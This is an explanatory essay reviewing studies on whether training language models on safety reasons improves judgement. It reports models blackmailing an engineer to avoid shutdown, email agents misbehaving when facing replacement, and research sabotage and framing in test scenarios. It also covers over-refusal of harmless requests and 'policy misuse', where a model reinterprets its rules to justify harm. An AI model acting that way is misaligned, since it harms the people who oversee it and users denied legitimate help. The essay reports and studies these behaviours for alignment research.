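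Training on reasons has worked less well in models that already reason. Ri and colleagues applied six published safety methods to four reasoning models. Four of the methods fine-tune a model on chains of safety reasoning, and the other two, RAPO and STAIR, also reward or prefer better reasoning. These are the results for two of the models, with harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused:

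| Added training | Qwen3-8B, harmful answered | Qwen3-8B, harmless refused | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful answered | GPT-OSS-20B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
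| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

Neither model improved on both measures under any method. After STAIR, Qwen refused about 46% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished them. RAPO did better, widening the gap between Qwen's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 7 to 30 percentage points. Some of that growth could come from Qwen refusing more often overall, because a model that answers nearly everything can't have a large gap.

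STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 examples of reasoning grounded in safety policies, was meant to make models safer but made GPT-OSS-20B less safe. OpenAI had already trained this model to reason from a policy, yet its harmful answers rose from 26.5% to 71.7% after training on STAR-1. Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. SafeKey, which builds on STAR-1, had almost the same effect.

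Training on another model's reasoning may have displaced what OpenAI had taught GPT-OSS-20B. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own reasoning, made the same model more cautious instead. But ThinkSafe trains only a small set of added weights, while STAR-1 changes all of the model's weights, so the source of the reasoning may not explain the difference. Either way, adding well-reasoned examples can make a model refuse less, much as fine-tuning on harmless data can.

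The training didn't make the models' thinking clearly more deliberative either. After ThinkSafe and STAIR, the first-token probe predicted the outcome about as well as before, and the chains of thought contained fewer changes of stance, both overall and among those that affected the answer. After STAR-1 and SafeKey, changes of stance also became rarer overall, but most of those that affected the answer remained. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.11, so the outcome was harder to predict at the start. The models might have settled it later, or training might have moved the signal somewhere the probe could detect it less easily.

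Ri and colleagues found that safety training with reasoning often fails to improve judgement. Training on bare refusals might have done worse, but they did not test this by training matching copies of the models on the same requests without reasons.

### Good conduct with and without the reasons

Anthropic compared training on actions with training on reasons in a different kind of behaviour. In earlier research, it had placed models in fictional companies where they could read email and use tools, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

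They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. As in deliberative alignment, they deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but it explained why more often. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%.

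These reasons appeared in the visible answers because the team had switched off the separate chain of thought. The comparison also changes more than the reasons, since the instructions encouraged openness and deference, and the answers may have conveyed those attitudes too. Some answers gave reasons even without the instructions, including one in which the assistant declined to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity".

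The team got a similar result from training that looked much less like the test. In a set of only 3 million tokens, the ethical dilemma was the user's, and the assistant gave advice. Misconduct fell to about 1%, a rate that training on transcripts resembling the test had needed about 85 million tokens to reach. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and without this rewriting the rate was 19%. Rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the answer's reasons either.

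In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Some of their other findings suggest that good conduct depends partly on the character the model takes itself to be. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though sabotage is equally wrong under any name. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

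### The same examples with different explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) separated examples from explanations more cleanly. The researchers trained two copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on different sets of documents. Both sets described the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one set attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements about cheese.

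The first copy also preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone, without the cheese fine-tuning, had a weaker effect. A model can therefore learn different things from the same verdicts, depending on what it has already learned about the reasons for them. This is good evidence that training on answers alone does not have to teach a model only the verdicts.

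The researchers then wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
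| Explanatory documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The method in the middle row follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, without its reinforcement learning, so it isn't a test of OpenAI's full method. With enough fine-tuning data, it matched the approach that uses documents on Qwen3-32B, where both brought misconduct close to zero. The documents may therefore mainly help a model learn from fewer examples.

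Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added many detailed rules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but explanations worked better than extra rules against what the researchers call *policy misuse*, where a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules.

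That resembles the difference between applying a rule and acting on its purpose. A model that has learned what a rule protects should be less likely to use the rule as an excuse for harm. The explanations may also just have contained more warnings against such excuses.

Other laboratories have had mixed results with training on documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of this training tended to disappear after reasoning training and didn't extend to realistic chat and agent tests. However, it compared aligned documents with misaligned ones, so it didn't test whether explaining rules makes a difference. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes similar training for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example conversations improved the model's behavior on every safety test, and training on documents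 improved it on most. Early versions trained on documents could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

### Reasoning or a broader habit?

The Anthropic experiments mainly measured conduct and values, and neither group looked inside the models to see how the explanations worked. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't have a complete mechanistic explanation. Their results show that reasons can help good behaviour spread to new situations, but habits can also spread this way. In Cushman's account of moral judgement, a cached value can attach to something as abstract as harming a person. A model might similarly learn that it is the kind of assistant that never deceives anyone, and avoid blackmail without considering why it is wrong.

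One sign that a behavior is a habit is that it continues when the reason for it no longer applies. Google DeepMind tried to train Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask without learning when asking was justified, and it began asking for clarification all the time, even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is.

The misconduct tests couldn't detect this kind of mistake. In all of them, the right choice was to avoid blackmail, sabotage or similar harm, so a model that avoided these out of habit would score as well as one that understood why they were wrong. Refusal tests can more easily check for both too much caution and too little, because some requests that look harmful deserve help.

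Researchers could adapt the cheese experiment to refusals. Two copies of a base model would read different explanations for the same rule against helping people open other people's doors. In one set of documents, the reason would be that the owner hasn't agreed. In the other, it would be that untrained people injure themselves when they force a lock. Both copies would then learn from the same bare refusals, and face requests where the two reasons lead to different answers:

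| Request | Learned that consent matters | Learned that injury matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour has agreed, user has no training | Helps | Refuses |
| Neighbour hasn't agreed, user is a trained locksmith | Refuses | Helps |

If both copies refused both requests, they would probably have learned only the verdict. If they differed as predicted in the table, the explanations would have shaped what they learned, but each copy might still have stored a broader rule such as "with permission, help". In a harder version, the model would have to work out how a new fact bears on the reason. For example, the prompt could say that the neighbour agreed, but include a tenancy record showing that she moved out last month and no longer has the right to let people in. The consent copy should now refuse. The injury copy should still refuse the untrained user, because the record doesn't affect his risk of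 injury.

The researchers could then look for the mechanism by replacing each copy's internal signal for the owner's consent with the signal from a request where the owner had refused. This should change the decision in the consent copy but not in the injury copy. Comparing the copies' refusal directions wouldn't be enough, because the directions could be identical.
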